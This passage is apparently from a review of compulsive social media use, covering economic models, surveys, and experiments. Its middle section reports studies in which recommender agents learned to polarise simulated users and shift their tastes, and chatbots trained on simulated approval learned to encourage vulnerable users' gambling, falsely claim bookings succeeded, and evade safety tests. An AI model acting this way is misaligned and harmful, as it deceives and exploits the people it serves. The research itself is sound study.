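Much depends on the assumptions, however. Becker and Murphy's definition of rationality is weak enough to include someone who gives no weight to the future at all, and who may be badly off later even though she chose rationally. Their addict also has to know how today's use will change her. This is hard for a twelve-year-old to predict, and a learning agent makes it harder for anyone, because the feed changes as the agent learns about her. Finally, she has to carry out her own plan. A person with a self-control problem fails to do this, and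 an extra supply of tempting clips can leave her worse off by her own standards.

### Do choices reveal what people want?

Many economists would object to saying that users break their own plans. They would argue that people's choices are the best evidence of what they want, a principle known as revealed preference. Someone who says she would rather be reading but watches videos every night may just be giving the respectable answer. Her watching is better evidence because she gives up her evenings for it, while saying she prefers reading requires no sacrifice. These economists would add that researchers who trust her statements over her behaviour can justify almost any restriction as something she "really" wants.

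One reply is that people's choices sometimes contradict each other, which researchers can observe without a survey. In *Just One More Clip*, Bao (2025) studied payments for an American drama series of 80 one-minute episodes. Viewers unlock episodes with non-refundable tokens, which are cheaper in large packages. Someone who plans to watch the whole series should buy a large package, and someone who plans to stop soon should buy a small one. Many viewers bought a small package, used it up and bought another. On average, paying viewers first bought enough tokens for 28 minutes but watched 51. About 39% of them spent more than necessary for what they watched.

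A rational addict would foresee her habit and buy the large package at the start rather than small ones repeatedly. Curiosity could explain some of the small purchases, since a viewer who isn't sure she will like a series has good reason to start small. But viewers would know whether they liked it after a few episodes, and Bao found that they kept returning for more tokens at a similar rate however far into the series they were. The evidence for a self-control problem is fairly strong, though it concerns one series and people who were willing to pay for it.

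Bao explains the pattern with a temptation that lasts only a few minutes. Suppose each minute of watching is worth 1 point less to a viewer than what she could do instead, but anything in the next two minutes seems 3 points better than it is. The next two one-minute clips then seem worth 2 points each, and any after that seem worth −1. She plans to watch two clips and stop, but after those, the next two look just as good, so she keeps watching. She would not start a ten-minute video, because it seems worth −4 as a whole (ten minutes at −1, plus 3 points for each of the first two). She would also stop watching clips if she had to wait two minutes for the next one, because the temptation would pass by then. Short clips can therefore cause overuse without a learning agent, although an agent may make it worse by finding the clips that tempt her most.

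A weakness of the reply is that Kleinberg and colleagues assume, rather than show, that system 2's preferences are the user's real ones. A tired nurse who planned to study but watched comedy instead may have planned badly. The token purchases show that viewers' plans and actions differ, but other evidence is needed to show that the plans were wiser.

### Does the need to keep users protect them?

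A second objection is that although people have self-control problems, firms will limit the damage. A firm that cares about next year's revenue has to keep its users reasonably happy, so on this view most of the problem would go away if firms planned further ahead.

The objection is partly right. In the worked example, a platform that noticed users leaving would never raise p to 0.95. But it would have no reason to stop much below 10/11, where the user's net value is zero. The threat of leaving keeps her from being worse off than she would be without the app, but it doesn't ensure that she gains from using it. Habit weakens even this protection, because a person with a large habit stock may find an evening without the app worse than she would have before she started using it.

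People also stay on a platform because other people do. UNSW's *How do social media platforms trap users in networks* (2026) reports that students would want $59 on average to leave TikTok for four weeks, yet would pay $28 to have it switched off for everyone. A student who leaves alone misses what her friends share, so each student stays, and the app's retention would be high even though the students as a group would prefer to be without it. This also qualifies the argument that extra supply can't hurt a rational person, because her old plan may have depended on friends who have now moved to the app.

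*Addictive Platform Design* (Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues, 2026) models a dominant platform and a rival that compete for two kinds of user. Rational users consider the harm that engaging content does to them when they choose a platform, while naive users ignore it. An earlier paper, *Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2022), modelled competition between evenly matched platforms.

Rational users can protect the rest if there are enough of them, because they leave when a feed is harmful and the platform loses their time. In an invented example, a platform has 100 users and no rival. A mild feed keeps all of them for 40 minutes a day, or 4,000 minutes in total. A harmful feed keeps users for 60 minutes a day, but the rational ones leave. If 20 users are rational, the harmful feed brings in 4,800 minutes and the platform chooses it. If 40 are rational, it brings in only 3,600, and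 the platform chooses the mild feed.

Competition can remove that protection. Suppose a rival appears, and the platform can now keep its rational users only by offering an even milder feed, which people watch for 30 minutes. With 40 rational users, the milder feed gets 3,000 minutes of viewing and the harmful one still gets 3,600, so the platform lets the rational users leave and serves the harmful feed to the other 60. With 60 rational users, the milder feed gets 3,000 minutes and the harmful one 2,400, so the platform serves the milder feed and competition has made everyone's feed better. Banchio and colleagues derive the same pattern more generally. When a dominant platform has a large enough advantage, competition does nothing for users if few are rational, hurts them if an intermediate share are, and helps them if many are.

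Their results complicate the case for some popular remedies. Making it easier to switch platforms cannot help while few users are rational. The rational ones have already left for the rival, which can add harmful content until they are barely better off than with no platform. Teaching people about the harm reduces harmful content, but it may draw everyone back to the dominant platform, which could discourage new entrants in the long run. Keeping children off social media could improve adults' feeds, because a larger share of the remaining users would be rational.

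All of this assumes that a platform shows everyone the same mix because it cannot tell who is naive. A learning agent that personalises its feed might be able to roughly identify naive users from how they respond. It could then show the mild feed to people who would otherwise leave and the harmful one to people who would stay. Careful users would no longer protect anyone else, and retention would remain high in both groups.

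### Finding out which case applies

These models show that a feed can harm its users even if the platform means well, wants them back next year or has competitors. They also identify the conditions for this harm, such as content that leaves people wanting more, users who misjudge the downsides of a visit, and too few users who would leave. They cannot show how often real products meet those conditions. The value of p for a particular person's feed, for instance, has to be estimated from data. Brookings' *Digital addiction* (2026) provides one such data-based estimate, attributing about one-third of social media use to self-control problems.

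Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several ways for a platform to find out. It could ask people how much they meant to watch. If they wanted ten items but watched an average of 19, the overrun of nine implies that p is 0.9. It could also ask how satisfied people are after sessions of different lengths. If p is lower than q, satisfaction eventually rises with length, because a very long session probably means that the user kept finding things she wanted; if p is higher, satisfaction eventually falls. The platform could also compare the effects of design changes. If autoplay lengthens viewing of celebrity gossip far more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish.

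A platform could get some evidence of whether a feed benefits users without surveying them, by counting visitors as well as minutes. If a new feed lengthens sessions but fewer people open the app, visits have probably become less worthwhile, and people with better things to do have stopped coming. This method works only for users who can judge what a visit is worth. Naive users keep coming back even when their sessions harm them, so a harmful feed could increase their minutes without reducing the number of visitors.

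## Agents trained on simulated users

The two-item example showed that an agent that plans far enough ahead can gain by building up a habit the user regrets, but not that a learning agent would find this strategy. Researchers have tested whether one would by training agents on simulated users, which are programs that click, rate and change their tastes according to rules the researchers wrote. Using simulated users avoids the harm that a successful experiment would do to real people. Researchers can also look up a simulated user's tastes, whereas they can only infer a real person's tastes from clicks. The main experiments date from 2020 to 2024, and later work on chatbots is relevant to some of their assumptions.

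### Polarise first, please later

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, examined Stuart Russell's warning that a recommender trained by reinforcement learning might change people's opinions because doing so brings more clicks later. Their agent recommends 30 political articles in a row to one user. Each time, it chooses between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source, and is rewarded for clicks. One of the five simulated users, the "strong left" user, starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on either of the others. The agent can change users in only one way. Showing partisans an article from the opposing side makes them more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a 75% chance. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this effect on studies in which exposure to opposing views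 on social media hardened people's opinions.

A hypothetical example shows why the planning horizon matters. Suppose each right-wing article raises the strong left user's click rate for left-wing articles by five percentage points. Each time the agent shows a right-wing article instead of a left-wing one, it loses 0.3 clicks on average but gains 0.05 clicks on every left-wing article it shows afterwards, so it needs six later articles to make up the loss. An agent that plans no further ahead than that will show only left-wing articles and get about 12 clicks from 30 articles. An agent that plans for all 30 does better to start with seven right-wing articles. Those seven get only 0.7 clicks in total, but they raise the click rate to 75% for the remaining 23, which brings the total to about 18 clicks.

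Kasirzadeh and Evans trained their agent with Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning. The trained agent followed the same pattern with all four partisan users. For roughly the first quarter of the articles, it tested which way the user leaned. In the second quarter, it showed mostly articles from the opposing side, which made the user more partisan. In the second half, it showed mostly articles from the user's own side. The centrist user served as a control because opposing articles did not polarise that user, and the agent recommended centrist articles to them. The agent also followed the pattern with four other partisan users it had not been trained on.

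The manipulation gained surprisingly few extra clicks. A simple baseline that recommended ten articles at random, then stuck with whichever source had the best click rate, collected a similar number. About three of its ten random articles would have come from the opposing side, so it polarised partisans slightly by accident. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because the agent learned the manipulative strategy every time they retrained it, even though a gentler one got about as many clicks. A more hopeful reading is that a company in this position could give up the manipulation and lose few clicks.

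The agent was not instructed to polarise users. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022) goes further by studying agents deliberately rewarded for shifting users' politics.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, trained a shortsighted agent and a long-horizon agent on the same simulated users to see what a longer planning horizon adds. The simulation represents each user's taste and each item as a direction, like a compass bearing. The closer an item's direction is to a user's taste, the more she engages with it. Users choose items from the lists they see, and their tastes gradually move towards the kinds of items they expect to be plentiful. Users whose tastes lie near certain directions choose less randomly, so an agent can get more engagement from them.

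The long-horizon agent earned 31% more engagement than the shortsighted one. It also drove users' tastes far from where they started and into one narrow region. The shortsighted agent had the same effect, but it was much weaker.

### Shortsighted agents can change users too

An agent that is trained to maximise only the current click has no incentive to change a user's taste, but it may change it anyway. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, analyse a user whose taste moves towards items she likes and away from items she dislikes. If θ is the angle between her taste and an item she likes at least a little, their equations imply that each showing of the item divides tan θ by 1 + η, where η measures how impressionable she is. With η = 0.1 and a starting angle of 60°, ten showings of the same item reduce the angle to 34°, and 25 showings reduce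 it to 9°. The recommender in this calculation shows the same item every time, so it neither plans nor learns.

In that case the change is a side effect, but training can also favour agents that benefit from the changes they cause. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that this can happen even when engineers meant the agents to be shortsighted. A recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve its score by making better predictions or by making its audience easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues call the incentive to change the audience "hidden" if the agent behaves as though it did not exist. Planning only one step ahead should hide the incentive, because the benefits of changing the audience come later.

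Krueger and colleagues tested this with a simple game. In each round an agent cooperates or defects. Cooperating loses the agent half a point immediately and earns it a full point in the next round, so an agent that counts only the current round should always defect. With ordinary training, agents almost always did. The researchers then added population-based training, in which many agents learn side by side and copies of the best fifth regularly replace the worst fifth. Agents now often cooperated, especially in large populations, even though each one still learned only from the current round. Cooperation spread because an agent that happened to cooperate had usually cooperated in the previous round too, so it received the full point, scored well and was copied.

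Even without a population, a shortsighted Q-learning agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. Such an agent mostly repeats its last action, so it learns the value of each action mainly from rounds that follow that same action. Repeated cooperation yields half a point more per round than repeated defection, so the agent can estimate cooperating to be as good as defecting even though it ignores the future.

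Cooperation is harmless in this game, but its counterpart in a feed would be an item that increases reward only through its effect on the user. A company could select for such items without noticing if it ran many versions of a feed and kept whichever had the best figures at the end of the month.

Krueger and colleagues looked for the same effect in a simulated news site. Users become more interested in whatever topic the recommender shows them at the top. Types of user who like what they see visit more often, and the others gradually stop visiting. Over 20 trials, population-based training produced more accurate recommenders than ordinary training did, and these recommenders also changed users' interests faster and further. The audience typically shrank to a single type of user within a few hundred steps. Below 60% accuracy, however, population-based training changed users less than ordinary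 training did.

### A penalty for changing people's tastes

One remedy is to move agents to a different group of users before they can benefit from having changed the first. Krueger and colleagues did this by rotating agents among copies of the environment. This brought cooperation in the game down to nearly its original level, but it did not work on the news site.

Carroll and colleagues changed the reward instead. They started from a list of "safe shifts", meaning changes in taste that they were willing to trust, and penalised the agent for departing from them. One safe option is for a user's taste to stay where it began. The other is for it to develop as it would have done under a random feed, which they use as a rough stand-in for having no recommender at all. The new reward judges each item the user picks from three points of view and adds up the results:

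Reward = value to her present taste + value to her initial taste + value to her taste under a random feed

Getting someone to like an item she would once have disliked raises the first term but lowers the second. The table shows the agents' scores on each term, averaged over 1,000 simulated histories.

| Agent | Present taste (engagement) | Initial taste | Taste under a random feed | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
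| Shortsighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Shortsighted, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

When judged by users' initial tastes, the long-horizon agent scored worst without the penalty and best with it. With the penalty, it also beat the penalised shortsighted agent on the sum. Planning ahead therefore made the agent better at whatever its reward measured, including protecting users' tastes. This is evidence against the view that a long planning horizon is itself the problem.

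The long-horizon agent's loss of engagement was about 30%, which left it below even the unpenalised shortsighted agent. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but a company that sells advertising would probably disagree.

Nobody can directly observe a real user's tastes, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to infer tastes from records of what simulated users had seen and chosen. An agent trained entirely on this model and then tested on the original simulated users scored 15.52 in total with the penalty and 3.36 without it. The method needs an assumption about how people choose between items, but the model's predictions remained fairly accurate when that assumption was somewhat wrong.

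Deciding which shifts are safe is harder. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that nobody wants a recommender that works to keep people's tastes fixed. Someone who discovers jazz through a feed may be glad of the change, but the penalty still lowers the agent's reward. The penalty could also protect a bad habit. If a user arrives already hooked on gambling videos, her initial taste includes them, and an agent that weaned her off them would lose reward.

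Dean and Morgenstern propose recommending a mix of items whose effects on the user's taste roughly cancel out. If the catalogue is varied enough, this keeps her taste nearly constant, which is again a drawback for users who want their tastes to change.

### Language models trained on simulated approval

These recommender simulations represent each user with little more than a few numbers. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) instead used a language model to play the user. A chatbot replied to a message, and the simulated user rated the reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the chatbot towards the thumbs-up conversations and away from the thumbs-down ones, then repeated the process with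 the updated chatbot.

In one setting, the chatbot acted as a therapist to simulated users tempted by gambling, drinking, smoking and the like. It had been through safety training and at first gave sensible advice, but when every user rewarded encouragement, it learned within a few rounds of training to encourage them. It told a pharmacist with a scratch-card habit that her plan to sell medication from work was clever. In another setting, users wanted to book a trip or a table, but the booking tool kept failing, and the chatbot learned to tell them their booking had gone through. Problematic behaviour also rose sharply in three models from another family.

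Most people would presumably not reward a therapist for encouraging their gambling, so Williams and colleagues made only a minority of the simulated users do so. The chatbot could read a short profile of each user, and the profiles of this minority described them as gullible or over-dependent on the therapist. Even when they made up only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to give them harmful encouragement while still advising the other 98% properly. This gets more approval than treating everyone alike, because each group receives the replies it rates highly.

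The chatbot learned to treat vulnerable users differently even when their profiles did not mention gullibility. In follow-up experiments, half of the users were vulnerable. When the profiles differed only in favourite colour, the chatbot learned to encourage users who liked red and advise those who preferred blue. When the profiles and opening messages were identical, it had to tell users apart by their later replies and made more mistakes, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with the others.

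Safety training did not remove the behaviour. Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety examples into every round, up to 75% of the training data, but harmful advice in the therapy setting fell only a little. The chatbot's scores on tests for flattery and toxic language improved, so a company that relied on those tests would have thought the problem was shrinking. The tests also did not detect the targeting of vulnerable users, since a chatbot trained with 2% vulnerable users scored no worse than the original model.

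Filtering worked better. A separate language model discarded conversations it judged harmful before the chatbot could learn from them, which often reduced the harm. In the booking setting, however, the chatbot stopped lying and instead learned to talk users out of their trips, and the filter tended to let those conversations through.

The harmful behaviour emerged without a long planning horizon. The therapy conversations ended after a single reply, so there was no later reward to plan for. The chatbot learned to identify users who would approve of bad advice and gave it to them. Extending the horizon to as many as ten steps did not clearly increase the harm, and Williams and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. The evidence that longer planning makes manipulation worse therefore comes from the simple recommenders rather than language models.

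### Did the researchers build in the result?

These experiments cannot show how often or how strongly real systems manipulate people. Anyone can write a simulated user who is easy to manipulate, and one could object that an agent that then manipulates her reveals nothing about real people. The researchers concede much of this. Krueger and colleagues say that users in their news site change "by construction". Carroll and colleagues chose a set-up in which a long-horizon agent would act on its incentive, and say that not all real settings will be like that. Williams and colleagues call parts of their design unrealistic.

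Comparisons between agents in the same simulation are stronger evidence, because every agent faces the same manipulable users. Carroll and colleagues' long-horizon agent shifted users much further than their shortsighted one, and population-based training changed users more than ordinary training did. The simulation's rules allow users to change, but they do not explain these differences between agents. Kasirzadeh and Evans' agent polarised users before pleasing them, although no one programmed it to do so. If changing real users can increase an agent's reward, ordinary training methods can produce an agent that changes them.

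The targeting result needs the weakest assumption about people, which is that a few users reward harmful replies and can be identified from their profiles or messages. There is some evidence that people respond well to flattery. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than humans did, and that people trusted flattering models more. Williams and colleagues also cite an experiment in which training on the ratings of paid human evaluators led models to mislead those evaluators about factual and coding answers. Both findings make it more plausible that models can learn to win real people's approval by flattering or misleading them, although neither shows a chatbot singling out vulnerable people.

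The simulated raters are a weaker point. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) warns that language models trained as assistants tend to be positive and subservient, so they imitate typical people poorly. A model playing a gambler may be more grateful for encouragement than most gamblers. That would exaggerate how fast the chatbot learned harmful behaviour when every user rewarded it. This matters less for the 2% result, where the other users rewarded good advice.

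Recent papers disagree about how much feedback contributes to flattery in general. *Position* (2026), which calls for language models designed around users' wellbeing, argues that rewarding affirmation teaches a model to confuse emotional support with agreement, and that flattery is a predictable result of training for short-term approval. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) argues that flattery arises mainly in two earlier stages of training, when a model learns to predict text and then to imitate example answers. If so, a chatbot's flattery is not by itself evidence that user feedback caused it.

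The results of Williams and colleagues are compatible with this. In their political conversations, the chatbot already agreed with users a great deal before feedback training, and it agreed more afterwards. They compared the same model before and after training, so the increase is attributable to the feedback.

### Changed tastes and compulsive use

Most of these simulations leave out behaviour needed to study compulsion. Kasirzadeh and Evans' users receive exactly 30 articles each, and Carroll and colleagues' users pick something from every list, so no agent can keep them reading for longer. Users of Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site visit more or less often depending on what they see, but none tries to cut down. All three studies concern changes in opinions, tastes or audiences.

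Williams and colleagues come closest to modelling compulsion, since some of their simulated users describe gambling or smoking that they cannot stop. But these users have the problem from the start, and the conversation ends before the chatbot's encouragement can make it worse. In a separate setting, users ask whether to start something risky, such as playing online bingo to relax. Those who go ahead have a good time and rate the chatbot's later replies more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and far more users went ahead. That is a plausible first step towards a habit, but the simulation stops before one could form, and Williams and colleagues consider it unrealistic that the harmful choice leads to higher ratings.

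A more direct test would train an agent to maximise watch time on simulated users who can leave, build up a habit and sometimes stay longer than they meant to. Theorists have described such users, and Xu and colleagues have fitted a simulator to short-video logs. Researchers could compare how long each user planned to stay with how long they actually stayed, and check whether the gap widened as the agent learned.

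## Surveys and experiments on use people do not want

Real people often try to cut down their use, which simulated users rarely do. Researchers can find out how much of their use people do not want by asking them, paying them to use less, giving them tools to limit their use, or switching an app off for a month. These methods test whether use conflicts with people's goals and, to some extent, whether it is hard to stop.

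### What people say about their own use

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022), in *Digital Addiction*, asked 1,933 American adults which everyday activities they did too much or too little. Social media and smartphone use ranked among the top five, alongside exercise, saving for retirement and healthy eating. Asked about their phones, 42% said they used them the right amount and almost all the others said too much. Those who said too much would ideally have cut their use by 34% on average.

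How much participants wanted to change their use varied a lot by app. On average, they would have liked to spend 22% less time on Facebook, the largest reduction for any app. The average participant wanted no change in time spent on email, news or maps, and slightly more time on music and podcasts. Messaging was among the nine kinds of app that people most wanted to use less, although friends write the messages and no learning agent selects them.

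Some people want to change what they watch more than how long they watch. In *SwitchTube*, Lukoff, Rao and colleagues (2023) surveyed 606 American YouTube users, about half of whom were trying to change their use or planned to within a month. About a third of their goals involved watching less, while about half involved watching different things, such as fewer comedy clips and more lessons. A feed could therefore work against users' goals without increasing the time they spend watching.

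Lukoff and colleagues also cite a study in which people reported how often they gave in to temptations they were trying to resist. They gave in about 30% of the time for smoking and drinking, 35% for shopping and 76% for media such as television and social media. People may try less hard to resist media because watching one more video has little consequence, so the higher rate doesn't mean that videos are more tempting than cigarettes.

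### Feeling addicted and showing symptoms

The psychologists Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood surveyed 380 American Instagram users, with an average age of 44, to compare how addicted they felt with the symptoms they reported. According to Nature Asia's *Instagram users overestimate social media addiction* (2025), 18% at least somewhat agreed that they were addicted and 5% agreed strongly, but only 2% had symptoms that indicated a risk of addiction. Two per cent of 380 is about eight people, so the true share could easily be 1% or 4%. It could also be higher among younger users. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Adults who use Instagram a lot overestimate its "addictive" nature* (2025), the psychologist Natalia Martín-María calls the participants' age the main limitation and recommends repeating the study with people aged 12 to 30.

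Anderson and Wood suspect that news coverage contributes to the gap. They found that 4,383 American news articles mentioned "social media addiction" over three years, while 50 mentioned "social media habit". They then asked some of a second group of 824 users to reflect on their Instagram use as an addiction. Those users then reported less control over their use than the others did, and blamed both themselves and the app more. The experiment shows that the label can change how people see their use, but the article counts don't establish that people learned the label from the news.

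People also use the word "addicted" loosely. In *Exploring the psychological dynamics of intensive smartphone use among university students*, one student called herself addicted because she constantly worried about keeping her phone charged. The researchers treat such remarks as the students' interpretations, not evidence of a disorder.

### What addiction scales count

Symptom scales are more systematic, but their results depend on the cut-off, as with gaming disorder. *Life Satisfaction and Instagram Addiction among University Students during the COVID-19 Pandemic* uses an Instagram version of the Bergen scale, with one question for each of the six elements of addiction. Each answer scores from 1 (very rare) to 5 (very common), and a total of 24 or more counts as addictive behaviour.

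The total score can mislead, as two invented examples show. A keen photographer scores 5 each on salience, tolerance and mood change and 3 each on conflict, withdrawal and relapse. Her total is 24, so she counts as addicted. A man who keeps failing to quit scores 5 each on conflict, withdrawal and relapse but 2 each on the other three. His total is 21, so he doesn't count as addicted, although his use looks much more like a compulsion.

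Estimates of how common the problem is vary widely as a result. *The association between fear of missing out and social media addiction* cites about 24% of social media users. Messedi, Kolsi and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of instagram addiction on self esteem in Tunisian doctors*, used a different scale in an online survey of 106 doctors and classed 42.5% as addicted. It seems unlikely that more than two in five of these doctors were addicted in the sense used for gambling, where the word means losing control of an activity that is damaging one's life.

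Gunschera (2026) warns that scales modelled on drug addiction may treat normal behaviour as an illness and distract researchers from the mental processes that keep harmful use going.

Psychologists disagree about whether "addiction" is the right word. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026), an opinion piece critical of recent court verdicts, quotes the clinical psychologist Jacqueline Nesi describing both sides. Some researchers think that loss of control, withdrawal-like symptoms and continued use despite harm are enough to justify a diagnosis. Others reply that the evidence relies on self-reports, that findings have not been replicated and that many heavy users are impaired only if they already had other problems. Nesi thinks the word may fit a small number of people who cannot stop despite serious impairment, but not the vast majority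 of users. She adds that reserving the word for this small group strengthens the case for holding platforms accountable.

Clinicians do see serious cases. Esther Rincón, a psychologist quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, describes children whose use goes along with school failure and family conflict. Patients rarely come to her saying they are addicted to Instagram. The problem usually emerges alongside another, such as anxiety, depression or drug addiction, which makes it hard to tell what caused what. Rincón considers a nightly scroll just a habit unless missing it leaves someone restless or irritable.

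Self-reported time can also be inaccurate, because people are bad at counting things they do often and without much thought, as *Systematic Bias in Self-Reported Social Media Use* explains, and stereotypes about heavy users may inflate their estimates. Logging software avoids these problems, but a phone's log doesn't include laptop use.

### Paying people to use less

Allcott and colleagues combined phone logs with a randomised experiment between March and July 2020. They define addiction as economists do, as habit formation combined with self-control problems, which is much broader than a clinical diagnosis. To measure the two parts, they paid some participants to reduce their use and let some set limits on their own use.

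They recruited people through Facebook and Instagram advertisements that didn't mention phone use. Participants installed an app that recorded what was on the screen every five seconds. The study focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which together took up 153 minutes of the average participant's day.

The researchers offered a randomly chosen quarter of participants $50 for each hour they cut from their average daily use over three weeks, or about $2.50 for each hour given up. During the offer, this group used the six apps 56 minutes a day less than the other participants, a 39% reduction. The difference was 19 minutes a day in the three weeks after the payments stopped and 12 minutes a day in the following three weeks.

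The lasting effect suggests that use is habit-forming, but Allcott and colleagues cannot tell which form the habit takes. Someone who spends three weeks away from Facebook may stop reaching for it automatically, or may lose touch with the people she used to talk to there.

The same experiment tested whether people behave like Becker and Murphy's rational addict. Participants learned about the payments three weeks in advance. A rational addict would have started cutting down at once, because a weaker habit would make the paid weeks easier. Allcott and colleagues calculate that rational addicts would have cut their use by about 16 minutes a day while they waited. In the second half of the wait, participants actually cut it by about 2 minutes a day. Yet they knew about the habit, since they correctly predicted that their use would stay lower after the payments ended.

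Most of these people could give up a good part of their use for $2.50 an hour, so that part was neither very valuable to them nor very hard to stop. Since the 39% cut is an average, a few people may still have tried to earn the money and failed.

### Letting people set their own limits

Allcott and colleagues independently gave 60% of participants a tool for setting a daily time limit on each app. A new limit took effect the next day. When time ran out, the app closed, and most people could reopen it only after a delay or not at all. Limits were optional, but 89% of these participants set one that would have reduced their earlier use, and 78% still had such limits more than three weeks after the last survey.

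Use of the six apps fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. People spent about 12 of those minutes on other phone apps, which they had been less likely to limit. Whether that counts as failure depends on the apps, since someone who replaces half an hour of Facebook with podcasts may have got what she wanted.

Participants would give up an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks. This is stronger evidence than a survey complaint because they were choosing between the tool and money. Only a few randomly selected participants actually got what they chose, but nobody knew in advance who they would be.

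Both treatments reduced self-reported signs of addiction, such as losing sleep or having trouble putting the phone down. The effects on an index combining these signs with wellbeing were two to three times larger for people who had initially reported more of the signs or more interest in cutting down.

### From 16% to 31%

The Brookings estimate that self-control problems account for about a third (31%) of social media use comes from this experiment. The estimate is almost twice the effect of the limits because it is based on a model in which self-control problems increase use today, and today's use adds to the habit.

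Allcott and colleagues measured the strength of the habit from the weeks after the payments. In their model, one extra minute a day for three weeks leads to 0.34 extra minutes a day in the next three weeks, 0.10 in the three weeks after that, and so on, for a total of about 0.49. Those extra minutes strengthen the habit in turn, so the long-run effect is

Long-run effect = direct effect × (1 + 0.49 + 0.49² + …) = direct effect / (1 − 0.49)

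The limits cut use by about 24 minutes a day in their first three weeks. Dividing that reduction by 0.51 gives roughly 48 minutes, which is 31% of 153 minutes.

The calculation assumes that the limits removed people's self-control problems completely and did nothing else. People could often override the limits, which suggests that the true share is higher. But the surveys helped participants set limits to match their ideal use, and Allcott and colleagues expect that the tool alone would have had a smaller effect. The model also assumes that demand is linear, that habits fade at a constant rate and that one person's use doesn't affect their friends' use.

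A more serious difficulty is that the model predicts the effect of the limits should have grown over the twelve weeks, as weaker habits made it easier to use less. It shrank slightly instead, to 19 minutes a day in the last week. Allcott and colleagues suggest that people's motivation may have faded, or that habits respond differently to limits than to payments. Most of their alternative versions of the model give figures above 31%, but all of them rely on some assumption about habit. They observed the 16%, so about half of the 31% is an extrapolation.

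The effect also varies widely between participants. Brookings reports that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. The average participant was 34 and nobody was under 18, so the figures may not apply to children. They also don't reflect the growth of short-video feeds since 2020. The pandemic had increased most participants' phone use, although their answers about 2019 suggest that it had little effect on self-control.

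Social media can benefit users greatly overall even when some of their use is unwanted. The researchers estimate that self-control problems cost American social media users about $20 billion a year in total. They report estimates that a single platform is worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to its users.

### Switching off the whole app

Deactivation experiments test that overall benefit by having people stop using the app. In a 2020 experiment, people who deactivated Facebook for four weeks spent about an hour less on it each day, and their score on a wellbeing index rose by 0.09 standard deviations. Brookings also reports a 2025 experiment in which five additional weeks without Facebook or Instagram raised a similar index by about 0.05 standard deviations.

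These improvements are small. A gain of 0.09 would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th, though that is still a quarter to two-fifths of the usual effect of psychological treatments such as self-help therapy. The payments in the 2020 phone study also raised wellbeing by 0.09, mainly because people found it easier to concentrate, but had no clear effect on happiness, anxiety or depression.

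Deactivation also removes messages from friends and the useful parts of the feed. If the guitarist who practises with online lessons and the woman who stays up too late both lost their app for a month, she might sleep better and he might get worse at the guitar. A small average gain could come from many such gains and losses partly cancelling out.

### Hiding recommendations

A more selective approach is to change part of an app. Lukoff and colleagues built a YouTube app with two modes. One opened with a page of recommended videos and the other with a search box. Forty-six people who wanted to change their YouTube use spent a week with each mode and another week with a version that let them switch between the two.

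The switchable version generally made people feel more in control and more satisfied, and helped them keep to their goals. Many liked to search first and browse afterwards, so that they didn't see a page of tempting videos before finding what they came for. Forty-six motivated volunteers are too few to predict how the public would respond, and a week is a short time to test whether people keep using a tool.

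Lukoff and colleagues cite evidence that stricter versions of such tools cut screen time more but also frustrate people, who may then abandon them. Users of one earlier tool tended to start with difficult restrictions and gradually move to easier ones. People who know they lack self-control may therefore still need self-control when they choose the tool.

Autoplay, which starts the next video unless the viewer stops it, is an even narrower target. Lukoff and colleagues list autoplay and recommendations among the YouTube features that weaken people's sense of control. Viewers can already turn autoplay off, but comparing those who do with those who don't would be misleading, because people who turn it off are probably trying to watch less anyway. A trial would have to turn it off for randomly chosen viewers, and even then it would measure the effect of a fixed feature, not of learning.

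### Staying because others stay

People may also be stuck on an app for reasons unrelated to self-control. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment behind UNSW's figures for TikTok, which students would pay to have switched off for everyone. More than 1,000 American students put a price on TikTok or Instagram in three situations. In the first, a student deactivated her own account for four weeks while everyone else stayed. In the second, the other participating students at her university deactivated theirs too. In the third, she said whether she would pay, or need to be paid, to have all of these accounts deactivated, including her own. The researchers promised to carry out the mass deactivation if they could recruit two-thirds of the students at a university.

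*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) gives updated figures for TikTok. The average user valued four weeks of access at $55 if others stayed and $39 if many of them left, but would pay $24 to have TikTok switched off for everyone. If life without TikTok on campus counts as zero, using it along with everyone else is worth −$24 to her. Leaving alone would make her another $55 worse off, at −$79, so she stays.

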